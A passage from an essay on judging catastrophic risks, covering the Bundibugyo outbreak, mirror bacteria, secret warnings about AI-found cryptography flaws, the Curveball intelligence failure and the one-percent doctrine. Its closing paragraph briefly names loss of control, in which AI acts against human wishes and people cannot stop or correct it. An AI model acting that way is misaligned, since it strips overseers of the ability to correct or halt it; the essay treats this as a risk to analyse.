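Nuzzo (2026), in *Known pathogen, unprepared system*, takes the outbreak as evidence against preparing for one pathogen at a time and recommends tests that cover whole families of viruses. The narrow focus on one pathogen explains the failed test well, but the vaccine was missing for another reason. *From market failure to epidemic preparedness*, by Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, attributes its absence to a lack of buyers. Bundibugyo outbreaks were rare, so companies had no reason to expect a return. A detailed scenario would not have changed this unless somebody had also offered to pay for a vaccine.

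General preparation sped up the search for a vaccine. Lurie and Kelland (2026), in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, report that CEPI activated six networks of laboratories, manufacturers and other partners within three days of the international emergency declaration. The Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough vaccine ingredient for the first trials of an Oxford University design that reused a COVID-19 platform. Researchers gave the first volunteers an experimental vaccine 80 days after the first case report, less than half the time it took in the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016. Lurie and Kelland both work for CEPI, but they concede that the faster pace did not change the course of the epidemic.

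Testing whether the Oxford vaccine protects people began only on 30 November, according to AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026). That was 199 days after the outbreak was declared. Cases had more than tripled since the start of August, when WHO had counted 3,748, according to allAfrica's *New Ebola Vaccine Trial Launches As Outbreak Spreads in DR Congo* (2026). To stop an epidemic with a vaccine, people have to detect the virus, make the vaccine, test it, and reach those at risk, and every step has to succeed. The vaccine platform sped up one step, but violence in the region and weak contact tracing slowed others.

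### The treaty and the money

CEPI's "100 Days Mission" aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. For COVID-19, that would have meant a vaccine in April 2020 instead of December. Modellers cited in allAfrica's *CEPI Launches Global Plan to Secure the Future* estimate that this would have saved more than 8 million lives. Bundibugyo had no approved vaccine after 100 days and still had none at the end of November.

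Premium Times' *CEPI seeks $2.5bn to prevent future pandemic devastation* puts the cost of CEPI's plan for 2027 to 2031 at $3.6 billion, of which CEPI had secured $1.1 billion at launch. CEPI (2026) announced that Ethiopia, Norway and Britain pledged another $240 million in September 2026, less than a tenth of the remaining $2.5 billion. The full plan would cost about $720 million a year. CEPI cites an estimate that pandemics will cost the world an average of more than $700 billion a year, so the plan would pay for itself if it reduced those losses by about 0.1%. The estimate is very uncertain, and CEPI quotes it while raising money, but even if the true figure were ten times lower, the plan would pay for itself by preventing slightly more than 1% of the losses.

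Governments have also negotiated a legally binding treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. Countries can't sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. They now hope to finish it by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* explains that developing countries could have to share samples and genetic data with no guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines.

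The negotiators face the same problem WHO's experts faced in 2018. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, quotes a draft that covers any pathogen able to keep spreading among people and cause a pandemic emergency. A note to the draft leaves open whether to add a non-exhaustive list of pathogens and whether to exclude influenza. A general definition would cover an undiscovered virus, while a list would make it easier to tell when a country has to share a sample.

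### When general preparation fails

Better sequencing and reusable masks are useful against many diseases and cost little compared with a pandemic. Other general measures are too expensive to use for every unexplained outbreak. Suppose that closing a country's borders for a month costs $10 billion, and that 1 in 500 unexplained outbreaks abroad leads to a pandemic. Closing the borders every time would cost an average of $5 trillion per pandemic, and might only delay the disease. Before taking such a step, a government needs to know more about the outbreak, such as whether the disease spreads easily between people.

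Spare capacity can also fail when it is needed. In 2012 the US government contracted with Emergent BioSolutions to keep a factory in Baltimore ready for a pandemic. In 2021 a mix-up there ruined about 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. When many buyers depend on the same supply, they can all lose it at once. By late April 2020, 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports of masks, medicines or other goods, so a hospital that had planned to buy masks abroad might have found that every supplier had stopped selling.

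Some precautions create dangers of their own. In 2021 the US Agency for International Development began a $125 million programme to look for unknown viruses in wild animals. Supporters hoped it would give vaccine developers a head start. Critics feared that collecting the viruses could accidentally infect someone, and that identifying the most dangerous ones could help an attacker. The agency ended the programme in 2023.

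Defences that work well against some diseases may fail against others. Scientists identified HIV in the early 1980s and have studied it intensively since, but there is still no licensed vaccine, because the virus changes quickly and persists inside the body's cells. Someone planning a deliberate pandemic could also look for a disease that existing defences do not cover.

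## Mirror bacteria and dangers whose details are withheld

In December 2024, 38 scientists urged the world not to create mirror bacteria, a kind of organism that did not exist. Many of life's molecules could come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" units and its DNA from "right-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would be a cell with all these molecules reversed. Evolution can't produce one, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all the molecules at once, but scientists might eventually build one in a laboratory.

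In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues judged that a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away, but still recommended a ban on research aimed at making one. They offered a chain of general mechanisms that other biologists could examine, though they could not say which laboratory would succeed, how the bacterium would get out, or which species would die first.

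### From single molecules to ecosystems

Viruses infect bacteria, other microbes eat them, and immune systems kill them. Most of these attacks depend on molecules that fit the bacterium's own but would not fit their mirror images. Adamala and colleagues therefore feared that a mirror bacterium would escape much of what keeps ordinary bacteria in check.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Inference |
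|---|---|---|
| Someone can build one | Chemists already make large mirror molecules | Nobody has built a living cell from scratch, mirror or ordinary |
| It can grow outside the laboratory | Some ordinary bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness | A mirror version could do the same in the wild |
| Immune systems respond weakly | In experiments, mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies | A whole bacterium would also escape, in plants as well as animals |
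| Natural enemies fail to control it | Viruses that infect bacteria need a molecular fit | Predators and rival microbes would fail too |
| It spreads and kills many species | Invasive species with few predators can spread fast | A mirror bacterium would behave like one |
| Countermeasures can't stop it | Nobody has a way to treat the whole of wild nature | Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops would protect only a fraction |

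The evidence is strongest for single molecules, weaker for whole bodies and weakest for ecosystems. Adamala and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that they could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, and they gave no probability.

A sceptic might give each of the four middle steps, from growth to spread, only a one-in-four chance:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0039, or about 1 in 256

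These numbers are invented, and multiplying them probably understates the risk. The steps share a cause, so a bacterium that immune systems can't recognise is also more likely to escape its natural enemies. And it could do irreversible harm without infecting every species. Even 1 in 256 would be a high risk to accept for so little benefit, since chemists can make the mirror molecules that are useful in medicine without mirror bacteria.

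Several of the 38 had wanted to make mirror life themselves. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that some of them had received a $3 million grant from the US National Science Foundation in 2019 to design and build mirror cells. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the biochemist Kate Adamala, a former enthusiast, said she could list everything that still had to happen before someone could build a mirror cell. People who argue against their own research are hard to accuse of self-interest. But the 38 relied on one shared analysis, so their signatures are not 38 separate checks.

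### Objections and replies

The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, which supports a ban, concedes that nobody can confirm the worst of these fears without making the organism. Scientists can still test parts of the argument without making a mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues recommend studying how immune systems react to mirror molecules. If immune systems coped well, the most alarming step in the argument would look much weaker.

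British scientific advisers pointed out that reversed molecules might also make it harder for a mirror bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language report. Adamala and colleagues had already argued that a mirror bacterium might not need any special means of infection. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system clears them. If it could not clear a mirror bacterium, entering the body might be enough to cause an infection. This answers the advisers' point well if immune defences fail almost completely, but less well if they are only slower.

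Scientists could try to make the bacterium safe by engineering it to depend on a substance found only in laboratories. Adamala and colleagues replied that evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and that others could repeat the work without it.

Scientists also disagree about whether to impose a ban now, according to Huxiu's Chinese report *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). Estimates in *The story of mirror life* (2025) put the first mirror organism 10 to 50 years away. That gap may be closing, since in 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell that could grow and divide for a few generations, though it was not a mirror cell and not fully alive. The research organisation RAND argues for acting early because containment may become impossible as soon as the first mirror organism is made, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to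 Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. RAND expects few reliable warnings before then, whereas the reviewers of Rasmussen's reactor study could look for small mishaps that would come before a large accident.

### From a warning to a funding ban

Researchers, funders and policymakers later signed a call not to create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks, according to Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat*. In March 2026 a scientific board that advises the UN Secretary-General called the risks "extraordinarily high". UNESCO's bioethics committee wants a worldwide moratorium.

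The United States went further in July 2026, when it stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", such as work that makes pathogens spread more easily. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomed a footnote in the policy that extends the ban to mirror organisms. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Three days after the policy's release, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out their responses. That was already out of date for the United States but still largely true elsewhere.

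The American policy also replaced a system based mainly on lists of pathogens with one that can cover any biological agent, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. This avoids the gap in DHS's list of 28 agents, but it can also stop useful work. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could be too loose or too strict, according to the article on Huxiu. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of which concern tuberculosis, a slow-spreading and treatable disease. The footnote on mirror organisms is much narrower and stops little useful work.

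There is no binding global ban on creating mirror bacteria, and many of the existing restrictions don't apply to privately funded research. Scientists discussed how to govern the field at a meeting in Singapore in September 2026, but they still disagree about which research to restrict. The techniques that could one day lead to a mirror bacterium are also used to produce useful drugs.

### A 5% share for surprises

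In 2026 one biosecurity analyst estimated where the risk of a biological catastrophe that would kill a substantial fraction of humanity comes from. Excluding AI systems that might act on their own, the analyst attributed most of the risk to terrorists and other small groups, and about 5% to accidents by well-intentioned scientists. The analyst knew of only one well-intentioned project that could have caused such a catastrophe without anyone's malice, the effort to make mirror bacteria, and thought recent warnings had made that outcome far less likely. The 5% was mainly for similar projects that nobody has identified.

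Mirror bacteria are a good reason not to put zero in that category, but they are much weaker evidence of how large the number should be. If we count one such project in the 50 or so years since scientists began to alter genes, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from once in 9 years to once in 2,000 years. Estimating the risk of a catastrophe also requires the chance that nobody notices the danger in time. In the only known case, scientists noticed at least a decade early, which is a reason to lower the estimate.

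The 5% is also a share of an unknown total. If deliberate attacks and weapons programmes carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe per year, a 5% share for well-intentioned accidents means an annual chance of about 1 in 19,000. If the chance from attacks and programmes is 1 in 100,000, the same share means 1 in 1.9 million. The analyst could have cited the same evidence for a share of 1% or 15%, and admitted that the figures rested on "vibes and heuristics" and warned readers not to take them too literally. The figures are most useful as a reminder to allow for surprises.

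Adamala and colleagues cite earlier writers who had considered the dangers of mirror bacteria, so these dangers were not a complete surprise either. But nobody had analysed them thoroughly. More work on known worries might therefore shrink the residual category.

### When experts keep the details to themselves

An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. The analyst thought researchers should usually not investigate a dangerous possibility and publish it just to warn their colleagues, because well-intentioned colleagues were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by mistake, while a malicious reader might learn something. Mirror bacteria were the exception, because the people most likely to make one were well-intentioned scientists who would heed a warning. Adamala and colleagues published a 299-page technical report along with their article.

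Experts on other biological dangers may be right to withhold details, but this makes risks hard to compare. An analyst estimating the risk of nuclear war can discuss false alarms and missile silos openly, while a full case for the risk of an engineered pandemic might include the steps an attacker needs. This is why nobody can check the reasoning behind the specialists' 1% estimate in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

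The case for secrecy is that publication can't be undone. An attacker needs only one idea that works, and a vaccine against it may take years to develop. Even from a vague hint, an attacker can learn which of many possibilities the experts take seriously.

But secrecy also protects bad arguments. A biologist who has overlooked an obstacle may never find out if nobody else sees the reasoning. Someone with a weak argument can say "I can't tell you" just as easily as someone with a strong one. The people who impose secrecy may also have their own interests. In the 1970s the US Patent and Trademark Office told a cryptographer named Davida not to disclose the principles of his own invention to anyone except federal agents, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

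How much should an outsider believe a warning without details? Take 10,000 suspected dangers, of which 100 are real. Suppose that specialists would issue a secret warning about 90% of the real ones and, through honest mistakes, about 30% of the others. That makes 90 correct warnings and 2,970 false ones:

90 / (90 + 2,970) = 0.029, or about 3%

The warning has tripled the probability, from 1% to about 3%. Now suppose that independent experts examine every warning in private. They confirm 90% of the correct ones, which is 81, and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones, which is about 149:

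81 / (81 + 149) = 0.35, or 35%

Listeners now have good reason to pay attention, even though the public has learned no dangerous details. The percentages here are invented. The improvement depends on the checkers rejecting most of the false warnings, and if they shared the specialists' mistakes, their approval would add little evidence.

### A warning about encryption

In December 2026 the public received a warning of this kind about cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep data private and prove who sent it. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some systems now in use. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet encryption while testing unreleased AI models, according to Hindustan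 Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

Outsiders had evidence besides the companies' word. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the discovery was new and "valid" and concerned algorithms now in use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, though he also gave no specifics. Two rival companies had reached their findings independently. Both were spending money on the problem and had moved the replacement of their own encryption forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

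The public could act on the warning without the details because a countermeasure already existed. Governments had been urging organisations to adopt "post-quantum" cryptography, which is meant to resist future quantum computers. It relies on different mathematics and does not share the newly found weaknesses. Whitehouse called the discovery unexpected but "broadly speaking in the set of scenarios that we were contemplating". Planners had prepared for existing cryptography to fail, though they expected quantum computers to be the cause.

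The missing details still matter for deciding how fast to act. Britain kept its target of moving the most important services by 2031 and everything else by 2035. Whitehouse thought this was soon enough, but that organisations able to move faster should do so. A bank can't judge whether to follow that timetable or the companies' 2027 deadline without knowing how much computing power an attack takes and how soon someone else might find one.

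A lack of details had already led to rumours in November. An Anthropic employee privately sent cryptographers a 283-page paper about a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. Word spread that the company had broken RSA, a widely used encryption system. CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic* describes security teams preparing emergency plans and paying consultants before Anthropic published the paper on 30 November. The paper had nothing to do with RSA, and the joint statement concerned other findings, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*. Anyone who dismissed the rumour was right about that paper, but would have been wrong to conclude that the companies had found nothing serious.

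Hints leaked after the official warning too. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he could not give precise details, but when someone asked what was affected, he advised people to assume "anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography", according to Gongora, in *Digital security*. The advice was useful to defenders but also gave attackers an idea of where to look.

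The companies also cannot count on keeping the secret for long, because if two of them found the weaknesses within months, others may as well. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. Both appear to be continuing, on the grounds that a pause would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

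### Who can check a secret

Some claims about cryptography are easy to check. If an attack runs in a few hours, its discoverer can share the code so others can confirm that it recovers secret keys, as *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) explains. Claims about subtler improvements need more expert judgement. A computer can check a formal proof, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim.

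A mathematical technique called a "zero-knowledge proof" lets outsiders verify a claim without seeing the secret behind it. Google published one in March 2026 when it estimated how large a quantum computer would have to be to break a kind of encryption that protects cryptocurrencies, but withheld the design of the attack. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* gives as one reason for offering a proof that unsupported claims could themselves damage confidence in the currencies. The security company Trail of Bits then exploited a flaw in the proof system to produce a proof of an attack that appeared to need 8.3 million operations instead of 17 million. According to Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), Google repaired the system, and the flaw did not affect Google's scientific claims.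 *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that other researchers reproduced and improved the hidden design within two months.

The only complete test of whether something could cause a pandemic would be the pandemic itself, so biologists have to rely on trusted people who examine the argument in private and report their conclusion.

Cryptographers have begun to organise such reviews. In November 2026, 21 of them formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to advise on new attacks and how to disclose them, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). One member, Chris Peikert, has asked AI companies to give academic cryptographers access to their best models and to report failed attacks as well as successful ones. A biological panel could similarly publish how many secret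 warnings it had examined and how many it had rejected. That would give outsiders a base rate for judging the next warning without revealing what any of the warnings described.

The checkers need independence as well as access. When the cryptographers' group launched, it had not explained how it would choose cases or publish findings, or whether it had any formal authority, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Not An Anthropic Group'*. In a related dispute over safety reviews of AI models, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it removed confidential information but let evaluators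 disclose whether it had made major cuts. Companies have trade secrets to protect, but a reader can't tell whether a gap in a report hides a trade secret or a danger.

Secret checking is also unsuitable for some dangers. RAND considers secrecy about mirror life infeasible because the materials and skills are spread around the world, and destabilising because a country that hides its work may lead rivals to suspect a weapon.

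Checkers might also agree that a proposed pandemic is biologically possible but disagree a hundredfold about its probability, as the specialists and superforecasters did about extinction. If they all trust the same bad source, they can all be wrong, as governments were when they relied on secret intelligence about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

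## Iraq in 2003 and a detailed threat that was false

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that Iraq was making biological weapons in factories hidden on trucks and railway wagons. He gave the kind of detail that people who ask for a scenario want. In the transcript from The White House (2003), Powell describes an Iraqi chemical engineer who had supervised one of these factories and was present when an accident killed 12 technicians in 1998. Powell said production always began at midnight on a Thursday because Iraq expected UN inspectors to stay away on the Muslim holy day. He showed drawings of the equipment, cited three more sources, and said that Iraq had at least seven such factories on perhaps 18 trucks. President Bush also spoke of at least seven mobile factories, in a statement kept by The American Presidency Project.

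The factories did not exist, but the suspicion behind the claim was reasonable. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had made about 30,000 litres of biological agent and put some of it in bombs and missile warheads. It hid this until 1995, and American intelligence agencies had badly underestimated the programme. For most of the 1990s the agencies judged that Iraq could have biological weapons, but in October 2002 they said with "high confidence" that it did. President Bush asked the Robb-Silberman commission to find out what had gone wrong. Its *Case Study* traces the change in the agencies' judgment mainly to one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball.

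### What the investigators found

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons. In *Biological Warfare*, it reported no evidence that Iraq had or was developing mobile factories. Its experts examined two captured trailers and concluded that they were almost certainly designed to produce hydrogen. Iraq appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, though the team could not document that Iraq had destroyed them all. Iraq still had scientists who could have restarted a basic programme within weeks or months, but the team found no sign that anyone planned to.

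Curveball was the engineer in Powell's speech. He had sought asylum in Germany, where the intelligence service questioned him and gave its notes to the Americans but refused to let American officers interview him. Former colleagues and relatives later told investigators that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began there. Travel records showed he was outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. The CIA finally interviewed him in March 2004, decided he had made the story up, probably to win asylum, and withdrew his reports. Five senior German intelligence officials told the journalists Drogin and Goetz that he had never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them, and that they had warned the Americans about this.

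Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on the mobile factories, and the other three sources had supplied one each. American officials had declared one of the three a fabricator nine months before Powell's speech, but the Defense Intelligence Agency never withdrew his report and nobody told Powell. Another took back his story after the invasion. An official who read that "multiple" sources supported the claim could not tell that nearly all the evidence came from Curveball.

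### Why the detail was persuasive

In December 2002 CIA staff met to decide how far to trust Curveball. An officer who dealt with the German service pointed out that nobody had properly checked Curveball's background, and that his reports had become less useful once he no longer needed help resettling. A weapons analyst replied that Curveball's information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The analyst won the argument. A memo written the next day listed the "detailed, technical nature of his reporting" first among the reasons for believing him.

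The memo also said that American contractors had replicated the design and found that it worked. According to *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006), the arms-control expert Milton Leitenberg later concluded that nobody appeared to have built a working copy and that there were probably only drawings. Even a working copy would have shown only that such a factory was possible, because a trained engineer can describe a machine that works without having seen one.

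To judge how much the detail was worth, an analyst should ask how much more often it would come from an honest witness than from a liar. Suppose that Curveball's story began with a 50% chance of being true. Suppose too that an honest engineer would give a workable description 90% of the time, and a lying engineer 60% of the time:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6, or 60%

The detail raises the probability only from 50% to 60%. But it also gave the analysts something to check. Curveball had described trailers driving in and out of a particular site, and satellite pictures showed a wall across their path. Suppose that such a wall would appear in 5% of cases if the story was true, perhaps as a decoy, and in 50% of cases if it was false:

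(0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.13, or 13%

These percentages are invented, but one failed check can easily outweigh much technical description. The analysts knew about the wall in 2001. They discounted it because the rest of the story seemed plausible, and speculated that Iraq had built a temporary structure to fool satellites.

They treated other failures the same way. According to a CIA memorandum, years of fruitless searches for the factories by UN inspectors "indicate they are well hidden". Finding nothing makes it less likely that the factories exist, though it also suggests that any that do exist are well hidden. If there is a 50% chance that they exist, and inspectors would find them one time in five if they did, finding nothing lowers the chance to 44%. The drop is small because the search was weak, but a search that finds nothing cannot raise the probability.

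The commission blamed this reasoning mainly on the analysts' assumptions about Iraq. After missing so much before 1991, the analysts had in effect begun to demand proof that Iraq had no weapons. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed their conclusions, though critics of the war believe that some politicians exaggerated how sure they were. The commission wrote that being "seduced by a human source who is telling lies" is worse than having no human source, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*.

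People who distrust detailed scenarios can fairly cite this case, since the analysts, like the forecasters in Istanbul, found a story more believable because it was specific. But investigators needed those details to expose the story. They could look at a wall and compare a date with travel records, which would have been impossible if the informant had said only that Iraq had hidden germs somewhere.

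The detail, including the drawings shown to the Security Council, also covered only the first part of the threat, the claim that Iraq had such weapons. The National Academies note that a key public argument for the war was that Iraq might help terrorists obtain them. Some analysts doubted this, because a dictator who gave terrorists his most powerful weapons would lose control of them and risk retaliation that could end his rule. If, for example, there was a 90% chance that Iraq had the weapons and a 5% chance that it would then pass them to terrorists who used them successfully, the chance of such an attack would be 4.5%.

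### Treating 1% as certain

In November 2001 the CIA told Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists a few weeks before the September 11 attacks. Cheney replied that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...". The journalist Ron Suskind reads this reply from his book *The One Percent Doctrine* in a PBS NewsHour piece of the same name.

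This is different from taking a 1% chance seriously. Suppose a government fears an attack that would kill 100,000 people. It can do nothing, or invade the suspected country, which would certainly prevent the attack but kill 20,000 people. Or it can send inspectors and tighten border checks, which would halve the chance of an attack and do as much harm as 100 deaths.

| Response | Expected deaths at a 1% chance | Expected deaths if the attack is treated as certain |
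|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Inspect and tighten borders | 600 | 50,100 |
| Invade | 20,000 | 20,000 |

Someone who weighs the 1% chance of an attack chooses inspections. Treating the attack as certain leads to the mistake of invading, which means accepting 20,000 deaths to prevent an expected 1,000. If a government faced 100 such threats, it should expect about one attack and 100,000 deaths, whereas invading every time would kill 2 million people.

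The table favours the invasion because it assumes that a war removes the threat and creates no new one. If the war also had a 2% chance of provoking an equally deadly attack, that would add 2,000 expected deaths. Jeremy Waldron, reviewing *Worst-Case Scenarios* in the London Review of Books, writes that the Iraq war led to tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqi deaths, sectarian violence and a very expensive occupation. Most of the people who suffered this harm were not the people the war was supposed to protect, so a government that counts only its own citizens' deaths will find such a war much easier to justify.

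A 1% chance can still justify drastic action if the harm is large enough. If 5 million lives were at stake, the expected toll of doing nothing would be 50,000 deaths, more than the invasion in the example would cause. But reaching that conclusion requires comparing the two tolls, and under Cheney's rule the government would skip that comparison.

The Bush administration did not consistently apply Cheney's rule of treating a 1% threat as certain. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) observes that it plainly did not treat every 1% threat this way, and Bertram (2008), in *The one per cent doctrine*, points out that it did not do so for climate change. Powell said there could be "no doubt" about Iraq's biological weapons, so he was not presenting Iraq as a 1% risk either. Waldron thinks many officials who sincerely believed in the weapons might have put the chance that they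 existed at one in three or one in five. Under Cheney's rule, these officials had no reason to find out whether even that was too high.

### Harms that anyone can name

If a large enough harm can justify action at any probability, people can win an argument just by making the harm larger. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", a name that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in 2007. A stranger demands $10 and says that otherwise he will use magical powers to kill a quadrillion people. Even if the victim thinks there is only a one-in-a-trillion chance that this is true, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths, so the victim should apparently pay. If the victim thinks the chance is even smaller, the stranger can threaten to kill more people.

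One reply is that a claim should become less believable as the number in it grows. If the probability falls at least tenfold whenever the number rises tenfold, the stranger gains nothing by exaggerating. Another reply is that the victim has no better reason to think that refusing would cause the disaster than that paying would, since the stranger might punish people who give in to threats. Philosophers still disagree about exactly where a probability becomes too small to act on, and neither reply settles this. But the replies give no reason to ignore a 1% chance that rests on evidence, such as a known meeting between bin Laden and nuclear scientists.

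The second reply also applies to ordinary policy. The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that people should guard against a serious harm even without proof that it will happen. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions can cause serious harm too. Delaying a new drug may prevent an unknown side effect while patients die of the disease. City Journal's *Worst-Case Scenarios* gives the example of a government that closes its borders in case a cargo ship is carrying a nuclear weapon, which might cause thousands of deaths by increasing world poverty. In a passage quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Sunstein writes that if everyone had to avoid any action with a 1% chance of significant harm, the likely result would be paralysis, and even doing nothing might be forbidden.

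In 2003 the United States faced a frightening worst case whether or not it invaded Iraq. Iraq might arm terrorists if there was no invasion, but a war might kill a great many people and create more terrorists. A rule to avoid the worst can't settle that choice until somebody compares how likely and how bad each outcome is.

### Sunstein's narrower rule

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) still argues for special precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. He gives three reasons: people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and sometimes nobody can put a probability on the danger.

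For that last situation, some theorists recommend "maximin", choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two gambles whose odds nobody knows. In the first, you receive $100 or get shot. In the second, you receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Most people would take the second, because the extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot.

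Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, accepts maximin when the worst case is much worse than the alternatives and people lose little by avoiding it. Critics call this trivial, since everyone would pay $1 to avoid a possible catastrophe, while real precautions usually cost far more. Sunstein concedes that the objection has force. Ruling out the worst case for every pandemic, for example, might require people to stay at home indefinitely. But his two conditions still help distinguish between precautions. Inspections in Iraq would have met the second condition and an invasion would not, because inspections cost little compared with a war.

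Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible, which rules out the mugger. But as Sunstein notes, anyone who calls a threat too unrealistic to count has already roughly judged its probability. The rule therefore still requires some evidence, though less. Such judgements can also look wrong later. Earlier writers applied maximin to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date.

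### Measures that can be undone

In the example with three responses, inspections are better than doing nothing whenever the chance of an attack is above 0.2%. Invading is the best choice only when the chance is above about 40%. A government that knew only that the chance was between 1% and 30% would therefore have enough evidence to choose inspections, but not to invade.

A government can also end inspections if they prove pointless, or invade later if they find something, but it can't bring back the people killed in a war. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) compares an early precaution against irreversible harm to buying an option, a payment that keeps a later choice open. The same reasoning applies when the response to a threat, such as an invasion, is the irreversible step.

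Suppose that the chance of an attack was as high as 50%, so that invading was the best of the three responses. Suppose also that six more months of inspections would show whether the threat was real, at a cost as bad as 500 deaths. The government would then invade only if it was:

500 + (0.5 × 20,000) = 10,500 expected deaths

This is about half the toll of invading at once. France, Russia and China wanted the inspectors to have more time, according to RFE/RL. Powell replied that inspectors had needed four years to learn that Iraq was making biological agents, and asked how long they would take to find 18 trucks. His objection matters because if the inspectors had more than about a 24% chance of missing a real threat, and the government relied on their answer, invading at once would be better on these figures. But the figures assume a 50% chance of an attack, far higher than the evidence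 about Iraq could support.

Before taking a step it can't reverse, a government can ask three questions about a claim. One is whether the evidence for it is independent. Curveball's 100 reports were no more independent than two reactor pumps on the same power supply, and secrecy about his identity made this harder for outsiders to notice. The claim about mobile factories would have failed this test in 2002, when American officials already knew that one of its four sources was a fabricator.

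Another test is whether the threat works by a mechanism that experts understand. The factories passed this test because the equipment Curveball described seemed feasible. That may have been enough to justify a search, but it was not enough to justify a war.

The last consideration is how well the claim's earlier predictions had turned out, and here the record was mixed. People who doubted that Iraq had large secret programmes had been wrong in 1991, which was a good reason to keep looking. But Curveball's story about mobile factories had predicted an open road where there was a wall, and satellite pictures showed no mobile equipment at the site near Baghdad that the second source named. The analysts could have stopped believing Curveball and still kept their general suspicion of Iraq.

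## The demand for a detailed story of AI catastrophe

In September 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI might kill off humanity within the next decade. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) asked exactly how this would happen and described two broad paths. People might use extremely powerful AI as a weapon, for example in the AI-assisted biological attacks that forecasters have tried to estimate. They might also lose control of AI, so that it acts against human wishes and they can no longer stop or correct it. Most of the disagreement about scenarios concerns loss of control.

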